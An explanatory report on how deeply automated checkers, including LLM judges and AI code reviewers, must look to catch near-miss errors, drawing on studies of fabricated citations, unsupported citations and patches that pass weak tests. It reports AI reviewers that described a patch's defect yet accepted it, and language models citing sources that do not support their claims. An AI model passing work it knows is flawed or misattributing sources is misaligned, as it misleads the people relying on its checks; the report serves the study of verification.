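# How deep an automated checker must look to catch near-miss errors

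## What is a near-miss error, and what does it mean to check more deeply?

An automated checker is any procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of work without a person making the decision. Examples include a script that tests whether the links in a bibliography open, the test suite that a code change must pass before it is merged into a program, and the kernel of a proof assistant, the small piece of software that checks each inference in a formal proof. A large language model prompted to grade an output is also a checker, called an LLM judge.

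A near-miss error is a mistake that closely resembles correct work, such as a citation to a real paper that claims slightly less than the citation says, or a program that runs but occasionally returns the wrong total. People use automated checkers because there is more work than anyone can read, so nobody reviews much of it after the checker does. The errors that do harm are therefore the ones the checker accepts, and many of these are near misses. Check depth is how thorough a check is, and a checker needs enough of it to reject near-miss errors.

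### One sentence, five checks

The sentence "As Greenberg showed in the BMJ in 2009, analysing the network of citations behind a claim exposes distorted citing" is invented, but the paper it cites is real. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced 675 citations among 242 papers on one belief in muscle-disease research, and found that authors favoured papers supporting the belief and neglected those against it. Greenberg was more careful about the method in general, writing only that analysing such a network "may clarify the nature of a published belief system" and expose distorted citing. The invented sentence leaves out the "may" and so presents a possible result as a certain one.

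Five checks, each looking at more than the one before, treat the sentence as follows.

| Check | A citation it would reject | Verdict on the invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The link opens | A made-up address | Accept |
| Title and authors match | A working address that leads to some other paper | Accept |
| The topic matches | A paper on muscle biopsies, cited for a point about citing habits | Accept |
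| The source supports the claim | Greenberg, cited for the view that citing is free of bias | Accept |
| The source supports the qualifier | Greenberg's "may expose", cited as "exposes" | Reject |

Greenberg's analysis exposed distorted citing in the one case it covered, so a reader could even defend the invented sentence. But the sentence extends that finding to claims in general and omits the "may" that this generalization needs.

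Greenberg calls this kind of error citation transmutation, in which a hypothesis comes to be treated as fact through citation alone. In one of the real cases, a paper proposed that certain protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the unhedged claim that the deposits come first. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, also use the term for numbers, as when "approximately 70%" becomes "70%" further down a chain of citations.

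### Near to what?

A near-miss error is a wrong output that matches a right one on everything a shallower check examines, so whether an error is a near miss depends on the check. An invented sentence with a working link is a near miss for a script that only opens links, but a gross error for a program that compares hedging words, which can find it by searching for one word. A made-up address fails the link check at once, but it is a near miss for a checker that only tests whether every reference has the right format.

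Suppose a checker receives only some features of each output, such as the link and the title. If a wrong output and a right one share those features, any fixed rule must accept both or reject both, however much it is refined. *Theoria* (2026) contains a similar proposition, that verifiers working from a written record of a solver's reasoning cannot catch an error that leaves no trace in that record. One of its examples is a solver that misreads "at most" as "at least" and then reasons correctly from there. Comparing the start of the record with the problem text can reveal this mistake, but it may miss subtler misreadings.

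Near misses are harder to define for LLM judges, because the same judge can accept an output on one run and reject it on the next. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, handles this by giving each error its own probability of acceptance, whereas simpler models use a single rate for all errors. Nearness is then a matter of degree, and a near miss is an error with a high probability of acceptance. For a rule that always returns the same verdict, that probability is zero or one.

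### The five parts of check depth

"Check it more deeply" is an ambiguous instruction. For example, an LLM judge might read a paragraph of ten cited sentences and the titles of the ten sources in one short pass, then return one verdict on the whole paragraph. Its operator might send it only one in every five paragraphs. The operator can deepen this check in five independent ways.

The *unit* is the piece that receives its own verdict. If the operator asks for ten verdicts, one per sentence, the unit is smaller, but the judge still sees only titles and does no more work on each verdict than before.

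The *view* is what the checker receives or can open. To change it, the operator gives the checker the ten abstracts but still asks for a single verdict on the paragraph. Of the five changes, only this one shows the checker Greenberg's "may".

*Effort* is the work that goes into each unit. The operator might let the judge reason longer before answering, or run it three times on the same paragraph and titles.

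*Coverage* is the share of units that the checker examines at all. Sending the judge every paragraph instead of one in five raises coverage to 100% but doesn't change how the judge checks each one.

The *anchor* is what the verdict is based on. So far, that has been the model's judgement. The operator could replace it with a fixed rule, such as rejecting any paragraph in which a sentence shares no subject word with the title it cites. This crude rule would make many mistakes, but the verdict would no longer depend on a model's judgement. In other settings, the anchor may be a reference answer or the result of running a test.

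Strengthening one of these parts does not make up for a weakness in another. A judge that sees only titles will never find the missing "may", however long it reasons about each sentence, because the title does not contain the word. A judge that sees the abstracts but gives one verdict per paragraph may notice the missing word and still accept the paragraph because the other nine sentences are sound. Most of these changes also take money or time, so an operator has reason to find out which part is failing before strengthening all five.

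Security auditors have long divided thoroughness in a similar way. *Assessment Cases Overview*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST for assessing the security of information systems, separates "depth" (rigour and level of detail) from "coverage" (how large a sample the assessor takes). At the lowest depth, an assessor takes a high-level look at a document for required content and obvious errors, while at the highest, the assessor analyses in detail whether the document is correct, complete and consistent. Check depth as defined here is broader than NIST's "depth" because it includes coverage.

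This report uses "unit" rather than "granularity" because research on language models uses "granularity" in different senses. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "score granularity" for the number of levels on a judge's marking scale, up to 20 in its experiments. This concerns the form of the verdict, which is not one of the five parts. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses "granularity" for the number of steps a model writes between calls to the verifier, which is close to the size of the unit. A higher number means a finer marking scale in the first paper but less frequent checking in the second.

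### A finer unit does not bring a firmer anchor

The word "level" causes the same trouble, and the confusion can make a checker look more trustworthy than it is. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, surveyed 17 papers on "layered" or "hierarchical" verification of language models and found five meanings of the word. It can refer to how finely the output is divided, how abstract the concepts are, how serious a response the verdict should trigger, which component of a system is being audited, or the anchor, which is the source of the truth that the verdict rests on. Yin argues that the anchor determines how far anyone should trust a checker, and proposes a scale for it, the Verification Autonomy Levels.

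| Level | Source of the standard | What an acceptance guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's own declaration | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules drawn from the problem text or the code | A match with the rule |
| L2 | An independent reference, such as a known answer or a measurement | The answers offered are correct |
| L3 | One property that a procedure can always decide | For that property, the answers are correct and none is missing |
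| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, throughout the domain |
| L5 | Any property whatever | Impossible to achieve |

An answer from a second language model counts as L0 on this scale, even though it comes from outside the model under test, because the two models are likely to make similar mistakes.

Three of the surveyed systems show that unit and anchor are separate choices. SelfCheck, DiVERSE and Safe all check reasoning step by step, but their anchors differ. In SelfCheck, a language model regenerates each step and compares the result with the original, which puts it at L0. DiVERSE uses a smaller model trained on step labels derived from known correct answers, and Yin places it at L2. Safe translates steps into the formal language Lean, whose kernel then checks the proofs, which is an L4 anchor. However, a language model writes the statements that the kernel checks, so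 that part of Safe is at L0. Factcheck-GPT uses units of different sizes with the same anchor. It labels claims, sentences and whole documents, and at run time all of its verdicts come from a scheme built on GPT-4.

DiVERSE may be placed too high on the scale. Yin moved Factcheck-GPT down because the correct labels in its benchmark anchor the benchmark, not the verdicts it gives in use. Much the same seems true of DiVERSE, which was trained using known answers but relies on a model's prediction for its verdicts. Yin also read only the abstracts of 11 of the 17 papers, and no independent human raters have tried the scale. A language model that applied it without seeing Yin's answers agreed with Yin moderately, with a kappa of 0.43 to 0.55 (zero is chance and one is perfect agreement). Despite these weaknesses, the contrast between SelfCheck and Safe is enough to show that unit and anchor are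 independent.

Yin's distinction between L2 and L3 also provides a clear example of a near miss in mathematics. A system that Yin built answered a = 2 to a problem whose solutions are 0 and 2. A check by substitution accepts this answer because 2 does solve the problem. Splitting the substitution into smaller steps or repeating it more carefully would never reveal the missing 0, but computing all the solutions and comparing them with the answer does. Yin points out that a higher level doesn't guarantee greater accuracy, since an L2 checker can make fewer mistakes than an L3 checker on the cases that both can handle.

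### How many errors remain after a check

Four numbers describe a checker and the work it receives. Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects. The false acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, so a equals one minus recall. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The base rate, w, is the share of outputs that are wrong before any check, so it does not depend on the checker.

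Papers on verifiers often use "false positive" and "recall" in the opposite sense from medical testing, where a positive is a case the test flags. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checkers that supply the reward when developers train models, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and "recall" is the share of correct answers it accepts. The terms "false acceptance", for accepting a wrong answer, and "false alarm", for flagging a correct one, avoid this ambiguity.

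What a user of checked work most wants to know is how much of the accepted material is still wrong. Let N outputs arrive. Of these, wN are wrong, and the checker accepts a·wN of them. The other (1 − w)N are correct, and it accepts (1 − f)(1 − w)N of those. Dividing the accepted wrong outputs by all accepted outputs cancels the N:

share still wrong = w·a / (w·a + (1 − w)(1 − f))

This is Bayes' rule. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the same result in terms of the share of accepted outputs that are correct. It also states the result in odds, which are easier to handle. A check multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by a/(1 − f), whatever the initial odds.

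A hypothetical checker with a = 0.10 and f = 0.05 receives 1,000 outputs at a base rate of 30%. It accepts 30 of the 300 wrong outputs and 665 of the 700 correct ones, so 4.3% of the outputs it accepts (30 of 695) are wrong. At a base rate of 2%, the same checker accepts 2 of 20 wrong outputs and 931 of 980 correct ones, and the share falls to 0.2%. Its rejections, however, become much less informative, because false alarms rise from 35 of 305 rejections to 49 of 67.

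The miss rate, a, has a much larger effect than the false alarm rate on the share of passed work that is still wrong. At the 30% base rate, halving a lowers that share from 4.3% to 2.2%, while removing all false alarms lowers it only to 4.1%. False alarms do, however, waste time and damage goodwill.

Han's point about individual errors matters here because the formula treats a as one number. Suppose the 300 wrong outputs consist of 250 gross errors, each with a 2% chance of acceptance, and 50 near misses, each with a 50% chance. On average, the checker accepts 5 gross errors and 25 near misses, or 30 in all, which gives the same a of 0.10. Near misses therefore rise from a sixth of the errors to five sixths. If the operator runs the same checker again on everything it accepted, 3 errors would remain on average at a constant rate of 0.10. The expected number is actually between 12 and 13,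 nearly all of them near misses, because the first run has already removed most of the errors the checker is good at catching. In this situation, Han advises changing the kind of checker or the evidence it uses, since further runs of the same one add little.

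## What slips past a checker that only confirms a cited source exists?

A checker can test the link between a claim and its cited source at six levels. Each level down the table requires text that the level above does not use, so moving down mostly means giving the checker more to read.

| Level | What the checker must read | An error it still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier resolves | The link, the DOI (an article's permanent identifier) or the database number | A number that belongs to some other paper |
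| The metadata match | The title, authors and year in the database record | A correctly described paper on the wrong subject |
| The source is relevant | Enough of the source to tell its subject | A source on the right subject that contradicts the claim |
| The abstract supports the claim | The claim and the abstract | A claim that ignores a limit found only in the body of the paper |
| The full text supports the claim | The whole paper | A claim that is right in substance but stronger than the source |
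| The number and the qualifier match | The exact passage, word by word | A faithful report of a source that is itself wrong |

A deeper check can raise false alarms that a shallower one would not. If the evidence for a claim appears only in the body of a paper, a checker that reads only the abstract will reject a good citation that a relevance check would have accepted. A short script can do most of the work at the top two levels. The other four require reading comprehension, which in automated systems usually comes from an LLM judge.

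### Invented references in 2.5 million papers

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit in which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues applied the top two levels to 2,471,758 biomedical papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive, and dated from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. They cited 125.6 million references, and the team kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number that the main index of biomedical papers assigns to each article. This excluded the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026).

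CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a system that fetched the record for each reference's identifier and scored how closely it resembled the details in the citing paper. The system ran mismatches through a series of filters, then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It recorded a reference error if it found the paper under another identifier, and a fabricated reference if no database had the paper.

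The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). The steepest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread, but the audit could not establish the cause.

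News reports also give a rate of 56.9 per 10,000 papers for early 2026, up from about 4 in 2023, which counts fabricated references. One paper in 277 is about 36 per 10,000, so those 57 or so references were spread over about 36 papers. *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), an interview with Topaz, uses the same unit. Fabrication is rare among all the references checked, at 4,046 in 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000.

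Such a low base rate makes false alarms the main difficulty. A checker that wrongly flagged only one good reference in 10,000 would have raised about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications found. Abbreviated titles and typing errors both cause mismatches. Topaz told 林 that this was the hardest technical problem, and that the team used several layers of checks, including screening by a language model, and had independent human reviewers validate the results. The system's precision was 91%, meaning that 91% of the references it flagged as fabricated really were. If that holds for the whole list, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references actually exist, and the system wrongly flagged about one good reference in 270,000.

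We don't know how many fabrications the system missed, because its validation measured precision but not recall, as Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out. The excluded 23% of references may well contain a higher share of fabrications than the rest, because an invented paper has no PubMed number of its own. Each of the 4,046 fabricated references did have a number, and where that number belonged to another article, a script that only tests whether identifiers resolve would have accepted the reference. This can happen often. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, an experiment with the older model GPT-4o, 21 of the 33 DOIs the model attached to made-up citations led to real but unrelated articles.

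Topaz began the audit after a chatbot added an invented reference to one of his commentaries. He had checked the citations but missed it, and a journal editor caught it. When the team ran the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works.

Topaz told 林 that in older citation errors, the cited article was real, and the mistake was in a page number or in what the citing author said about the article. He added that systematic reviews had found errors of some kind in about a quarter of the references in medical papers. An existence check misses nearly all of these errors.

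### Real papers that do not support the claim

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim, using the same set of citations. Three models, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.1, produced 4,863 citations while working on unsolved biomedical research questions with ten search tools. Only about 35 of the identifiers, or 0.7%, did not exist. Even an existence check, the shallowest kind, can raise false alarms. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because the script recorded requests that a database had temporarily refused as missing records.

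A language model then read the title and abstract of each real source and decided whether it supported the claim fully, partly or not at all. GLM-5.1 was the main judge, and Opus-4.7, from a different developer, judged the citations again.

| Model that wrote the citations | Identifier exists | Full support | Partial support | No support | No support, Opus-4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
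| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.3% | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The GLM-5.1 row is based on only 97 real citations, but the other two models show the same gap between existence and support on much larger samples. If an error is any citation that does not exist or gives no support at all, an existence check would reject 35 of roughly 770 errors in this material, a recall of about 5%. With Opus-4.7 as the judge of support, recall would be 7%.

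In one case, a model wrote that the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine had stayed at about 91%, which was roughly right, and named the correct trial. But it attached the identifier of an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. A relevance check would have caught this error, whereas catching a citation to a paper on the right vaccine with a different result would have required a support check. Jeong puts both kinds of error in the same category, so the 15.9% figure doesn't show how many require a support check.

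These models rarely invented identifiers, probably because they could look papers up. The identifiers GLM-5.1 invented were mostly clinical trial numbers it supplied from memory. Jeong contrasts the 0.7% with a study of mathematical writing in which about 54% of the references were fabricated. An existence check is much more useful when fabrication is that common.

It is less clear how far to trust the 15.9% figure. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support in the full text, but when Jeong had 149 citations judged again on the full text, the share without support was almost the same, at 16.1%. A comparison with a human reader raises more doubt. One reader without medical training used the same titles and abstracts to label 50 citations, chosen to include many doubtful ones, and judged 6 unsupported. GLM-5.1 had judged 18 of the 50 unsupported, and Opus-4.7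 had judged 11. Both models flagged five of the reader's six, so they agree with a person about the blatant cases. On the others, either the models are too strict or the reader accepted papers that were merely on the right topic. Jeong leaves this open until medical experts label the set. Without those labels, nobody can correct the measured rate for the judge's mistakes.

A judge that gave one verdict per answer would have missed many of these errors. Answers with an unsupporting citation were about as likely as others to meet the benchmark's requirement for real evidence. Of the answers that met it despite an unsupporting citation, 73% also contained a citation that supported its claim, which can be enough for the whole answer to pass.

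Jeong had a language model write reference answers for part of the benchmark. Nearly all of the identifiers in their citations resolved, but about 74% of the cited papers did not support the claims they were cited for. Jeong therefore never graded citations against these answers, because doing so would have rewarded models for copying the errors.

### A relevant source can contradict the claim

In clear cases, it is easy to tell a source that supports a claim from one that is only relevant to it. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, give the example of a sentence that calls the Taylor series "a finite sum of terms" and cites an online calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series, so the citation is relevant, but it defines them as infinite sums, which contradicts the claim. The sentence is wrong by only one word, and a checker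 that looks only at the topic accepts it.

Researchers planted errors in about 60% of the cited claims in a long report on 25 subjects, from calculus to beekeeping. Of the report's 624 pairs of a claim and a citation, the link opened in 98.4%, the page was relevant in 79.3%, and the page supported the claim in only 18.4%. The last figure is low by design, so it is a poor estimate of how often citations support claims in ordinary writing.

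To obtain correct labels, the team had six language models judge every pair for relevance and for support, and a human reviewer then checked all 1,248 decisions. The models disagreed on 378 of them, 263 about relevance and 115 about support, even though judging support takes closer reading. They most often disagreed about sources that were on the right topic but did not agree with the claim. This was partly because their instructions were to consider whether the page would "provide supporting information for the claims", which is a question about support. As a result, some judges checked more deeply than the label "relevance" suggests, and others did not.

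Eight judges then took the same test, including two that had helped make the labels. All eight marked fewer pairs as relevant than the final labels did, between 42.9% and 72.0% compared with 79.3%. Their false alarm rates on support ran from 18% to 47%, so the strictest judge rejected more than 50 of the roughly 115 supported pairs.

The same judges rejected most of the claims with planted errors. Detection ranged from about 86% for the subtlest edits, such as understated numbers and mixtures of truth and falsehood, to nearly 100% for claims turned into their opposites. These figures probably overstate how well the judges detect errors. About 60% of the claims contained a planted error, but more than 80% of the pairs lacked support, so many unedited claims must have lacked it too. A judge could reject an edited claim without noticing the edit, because the page never supported the original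 sentence. A fairer test would plant errors only in claims that the source fully supports, and compare the verdict on each edited claim with the verdict on the original.

### Finding the passage in a full paper

A checker that reads the full text isn't limited to what the abstract says, but it first has to obtain the paper and then find the right place in it. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool for peer reviewers that attempts both. The tool extracts each sentence with a citation from a manuscript, compares the bibliography with scholarly databases, downloads the cited papers, looks for the relevant passages and gives one of four verdicts: supported, partially supported, not supported or not enough information.

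The tool obtained the full text of 571 of 992 references, or 57.6%. The share was 86% in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine, where many papers are behind paywalls. Of the 421 papers it failed to get, 231 had no free copy. About 7% of the files it downloaded were not the cited work. A full-text check can therefore cover far fewer references than an abstract check, especially in biomedicine, where wrong citations can affect patients.

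Finding the passage is also harder in a longer text. The tool placed a correct passage among its top three for 98% of the claims when the source was an abstract, and for 68% of a different set of claims when the source was a complete paper.

Researchers tested the model gpt-5.6-terra on 100 biomedical citations. When given the passages that human annotators had marked, it reached the right verdict 72% of the time at low reasoning effort, 73% at medium and 72% at high. When given the three passages that the tool's own search had ranked highest, its accuracy was 9 to 13 percentage points lower, at 59%, 64% and 62%. More reasoning effort made little difference in either case, so an operator would do better to spend money on improving the search than on more reasoning.

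On eight complete manuscripts with 145 citations, the tool's verdict matched a human annotator's 71% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved partial support.

### Genuine quotations that prove half the claim

A checker can skip this search if the writer has to supply the passage. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models 222 clinical questions, along with sections from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They told the models to attach a short word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program then tested whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. This is still an existence check, but for a passage instead of a paper.

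Next, an LLM judge received the question, the claim and the attached quotations, and decided whether the quotations alone proved every part of the claim. The judge was not given the rest of the guideline, because the aim was to test whether a busy clinician could verify the answer without opening anything else. Finally, if the quotations proved only part of a claim because a detail was missing, a language model searched everything the writer had read for a passage containing that detail.

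| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotations fully prove | Claims supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

For four of these five models, checking that quotations exist is close to useless for judging whether they support the claims. gpt-5-mini and claude-opus-5 get almost the same score on this check, although the quotations prove twice as many claims for gpt-5-mini as for claude-opus-5.

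A reader can confirm 37.1% of claude-opus-5's claims from the attached quotations alone, while an estimated 85.1% are drawn from its sources. The gap consists mostly of true claims with too little evidence attached. In one answer, the model advised a pregnant patient to take 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. A judge that sees only the quotation has to mark this claim as partly supported, while a judge with the whole guideline can look for the missing week, so the two can reach different verdicts and both be correct.

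The second figure is the weaker of the two because the program confirmed only that each passage found in the search was in the guideline. Whether the passage filled the gap was left to the searching model's judgement. The first figure depends on the instructions and on the judge. When the researchers asked for a passage that supports every point of the claim, instead of a short one, claude-opus-5's figure rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. A stricter judge, grok-4.3, found full proof for 29.6% of the claims with quotations, compared with 37.8% for the main judge.

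The search did not cover claims that go beyond their source in other ways. Among the 645 claims by claude-opus-5 that had a genuine quotation, the judge found 40 that made a recommendation sound stronger than it was, 9 that extended one to more patients, and 5 that turned an association into a cause. These errors, which resemble the dropped "may" in the Greenberg example, affect about 8% of the claims. Adding more quotations would not fix them, because the claim itself has to change.

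A claim can match its source perfectly and still be false. Zhang and colleagues note that a guideline can be out of date, so a claim it fully supports may still be bad advice.

### When the source supports part of the claim

Careful readers disagree most often about partial support. In another answer from the clinical study, the model glm-5.2 wrote that certain doses of two statins are preferred for high-risk patients because they can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. The attached quotation named both drugs and the patients, and mentioned "high-intensity" reductions, but gave no doses or percentage. The judge called this partial support. A cardiologist might accept the percentage, since "high-intensity" conventionally means a reduction of at least half, while a reader who sticks to the printed words would not. Both have read the quotation correctly, but they disagree about how much background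 knowledge a reader may bring to it.

Clear instructions reduce the disagreement but do not remove it. In the clinical study, two authors labelled 70 claims independently and agreed on 64. Whenever one of them disagreed with the LLM judge over full support, the human was more lenient. The same pattern appeared when Ref Verifier was tested on complete manuscripts, where the tool rated 25 of the 118 claims that the annotator marked as supported as only partly supported. In the study by Leung and colleagues, the judges had to answer yes or no, but 29% of the disputed decisions still included at least one score of a half. Splitting a sentence into single claims would settle cases where one half is supported and the other is not, but it would not settle what "high-intensity" means.

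A checker that only accepts or rejects citations must count partial support as either a pass or a failure, and this choice can matter more than the choice of judge. In Jeong's audit, with GLM-5.1 as the judge, 15.9% of citations fail if partial support counts as a pass and 62.6% fail if it counts as a failure. Replacing GLM-5.1 with Opus-4.7 lowers the first figure only to 10.6%. GLM-5.1 rates 46.7% of the citations as partially supported, while Opus-4.7 rates 28.1% that way. The choice also affects measured accuracy. On one set of biomedical citations, Mocan and colleagues scored their tool at 72% when they counted "partially supported" as "supported", and at 32% when they counted it as "not enough information".

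The "partially supported" category also covers very different errors. Ref Verifier uses it for minor overstatements, missing nuances and shifts of scope, and the clinical study uses it for both inflated recommendations and harmless claims whose quotation was too short. An operator who accepts everything in the category lets through a citation that turns "may" into "does", even when the checker has read the whole paper and detected the difference. But if the operator rejects it all, most of the rejected claims in a set like claude-opus-5's will be ones that the guideline supports. A checker that also records why support is partial, as the judge in the clinical study did, lets the operator reject the inflated claims and ask the writer for a longer quotation in the other cases.

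## How much more does an AI code reviewer catch when it looks harder?

Unlike a citation checker, a code checker can run what it is checking. A test suite is a set of small programs that call the code with chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. Test results are a firmer basis for a verdict than a model's judgement, but only for the inputs that somebody thought to include.

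### How a wrong patch passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues (bug reports and change requests) from open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives an issue and the project's code and writes a patch. The benchmark counts the issue as solved if the patch passes the project's tests. Developers wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix, not to rule out every wrong one.

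*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The task was to make Django pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches by AI agents leave out the conversion, so they fail if the password is, for example, an integer. All 25 passed the original test because it used only the password "secret".

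SWE-ABS strengthens the tests in two stages. In the first stage, a language model writes new tests from the issue and the official fix. A program then finds which nearby lines the fix affects, and the model adds tests for any of those lines that the new tests don't run. In the second stage, the model plants subtle faults in the official fix, keeping only versions that still pass the original tests. If a faulty version also passes the new tests, the model writes another test that rejects it.

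The top 30 agents had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of them. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Most of the improvement over the model's first set of tests came from the planted faults. The first set exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised this only to 198, as a test can run a faulty line and still miss the fault if it doesn't check the result. Adding the tests based on planted faults raised it to 251.

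### Ninety patches at three levels of effort

Writing better tests for every change is expensive, so many teams have a language model review the change instead. The operator can often set how much effort the model spends. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports measurements from November 2026 of how much difference this setting makes. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product that has a second model review each change before it goes in, and Zhang is at the same company. Both therefore have a commercial interest in AI review, although the paper's results are not favorable to it.

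Anthropic's Claude 5.5 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models (listed from largest to smallest) each reviewed the same 90 Django patches at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. Every patch had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The reviewer received the issue and the whole repository with the patch applied, and it could open files, run commands and write its own tests. It could not access the internet, the official fix or the SWE-ABS tests. It was told to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters.

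The SWE-ABS tests initially labelled 60 of the patches wrong and 30 correct. After the reviews were collected, every label was rechecked against written rules, and 11 changed. Eight patches went from wrong to correct, seven because the failing test depended on a detail of the official fix, such as the wording of a message, and one because the test was broken. Three went from correct to wrong because the official fix handled an input that the patch did not. This left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. Correcting labels after seeing the verdicts can favour the reviewer, but the original labels led to the same main conclusions.

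| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review | Cost per extra wrong patch caught, against the effort below | Reviews without thinking (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 | | 18 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 | $0.41 | 1 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 | $2.30 | 0 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 | | 5 |
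| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 | $0.12 | 4 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 | $0.30 | 0 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 | | 0 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 | $0.02 | 0 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 | $0.05 | 0 |

All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and missed only one that it had caught. The difference was also clear for Haiku, but Sonnet's fell just short of the statistical threshold. Opus made nearly all of its gain by medium effort, while the two smaller models also gained a good deal between medium and high. The Opus results deserve more weight because only the hypotheses for that model were registered before the main run.

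The cost per extra catch applies to a sample in which 61% of the patches were wrong. The SWE-ABS tests reject about 16.7% of all Django patches that pass the original tests. At that base rate, raising Opus from low to medium effort would cost about $1.50 per extra catch, and raising it from medium to high would cost about $8.40, because the operator would also pay to review many more correct patches. The share of accepted patches that are wrong would fall from 16.7% with no reviewer to 12.5% with Opus at low effort, 9.1% at medium and 8.8% at high.

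Opus answered without its usual reasoning in 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, and Sonnet did so in nine reviews across low and medium effort. All 27 of these reviews passed the patch. Twelve of Opus's 18 concerned correct patches, so passing them raised no false alarms, which helps to explain why low effort raised so few.

Remembering the official fix did not seem to help either. Given only the text of an issue, Opus could often write out the real fix from its training data, and for 38 of 67 issues it reproduced every changed line that the issue did not already contain. At high effort, it accepted 57% of wrong patches on the issues it remembered fully, compared with 31% on the others. Opus may have compared each patch with the fix it remembered and accepted near misses because they closely resembled that fix. These issues may also have been harder to review.

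### Defects that the reviewer named and let through

A reviewer that accepts a wrong patch may have missed the defect, or may have noticed it and passed the patch anyway. Across the nine settings, reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times. In 163 of these cases, the written review named a specific functional concern, and in 111 it described the defect that made the patch wrong. Language models classified the reviews, and no person checked the classifications.

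Opus described the defect in 23 of its 55 reviews of wrong patches at low effort and in 36 at high effort. It rejected 12 of those 23 patches and 22 of those 36, passing the other 14 at high effort despite having described their defects. Most of the gain from higher effort therefore seems to have come from noticing more defects, although a brief low-effort review may omit a defect the model noticed.

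More effort or a wider view may help when the reviewer never noticed the defect. If the reviewer described the defect but accepted the patch anyway, the operator could change the rule that turns findings into a verdict, for example by rejecting any patch with a specific functional concern. That rule would have stopped many of the 163 patches. But among accepted patches, Shen and colleagues coded the comments only on the wrong ones, so we don't know how many correct patches the rule would also reject.

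### Tests that are stricter than the issue

The main objection to the experiment, which Shen and colleagues raise themselves, is that the reviewers may have been right to pass some of these patches. Shen and colleagues had a language model judge whether each issue requires the behaviour that the failing test checks. The model judged that the issue clearly requires the behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches. It judged that the issue does not require it for 32, and that 14 are unclear. The remaining three patches fail no test, but Shen and colleagues had relabelled them as wrong.

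Leaving out the 32 doubtful patches lowers the false acceptance rate in every setting.

| Model | All 55 wrong patches: low, medium, high | The 23 that remain: low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 67%, 47%, 45% | 57%, 39%, 35% |
| Sonnet | 65%, 60%, 49% | 52%, 48%, 39% |
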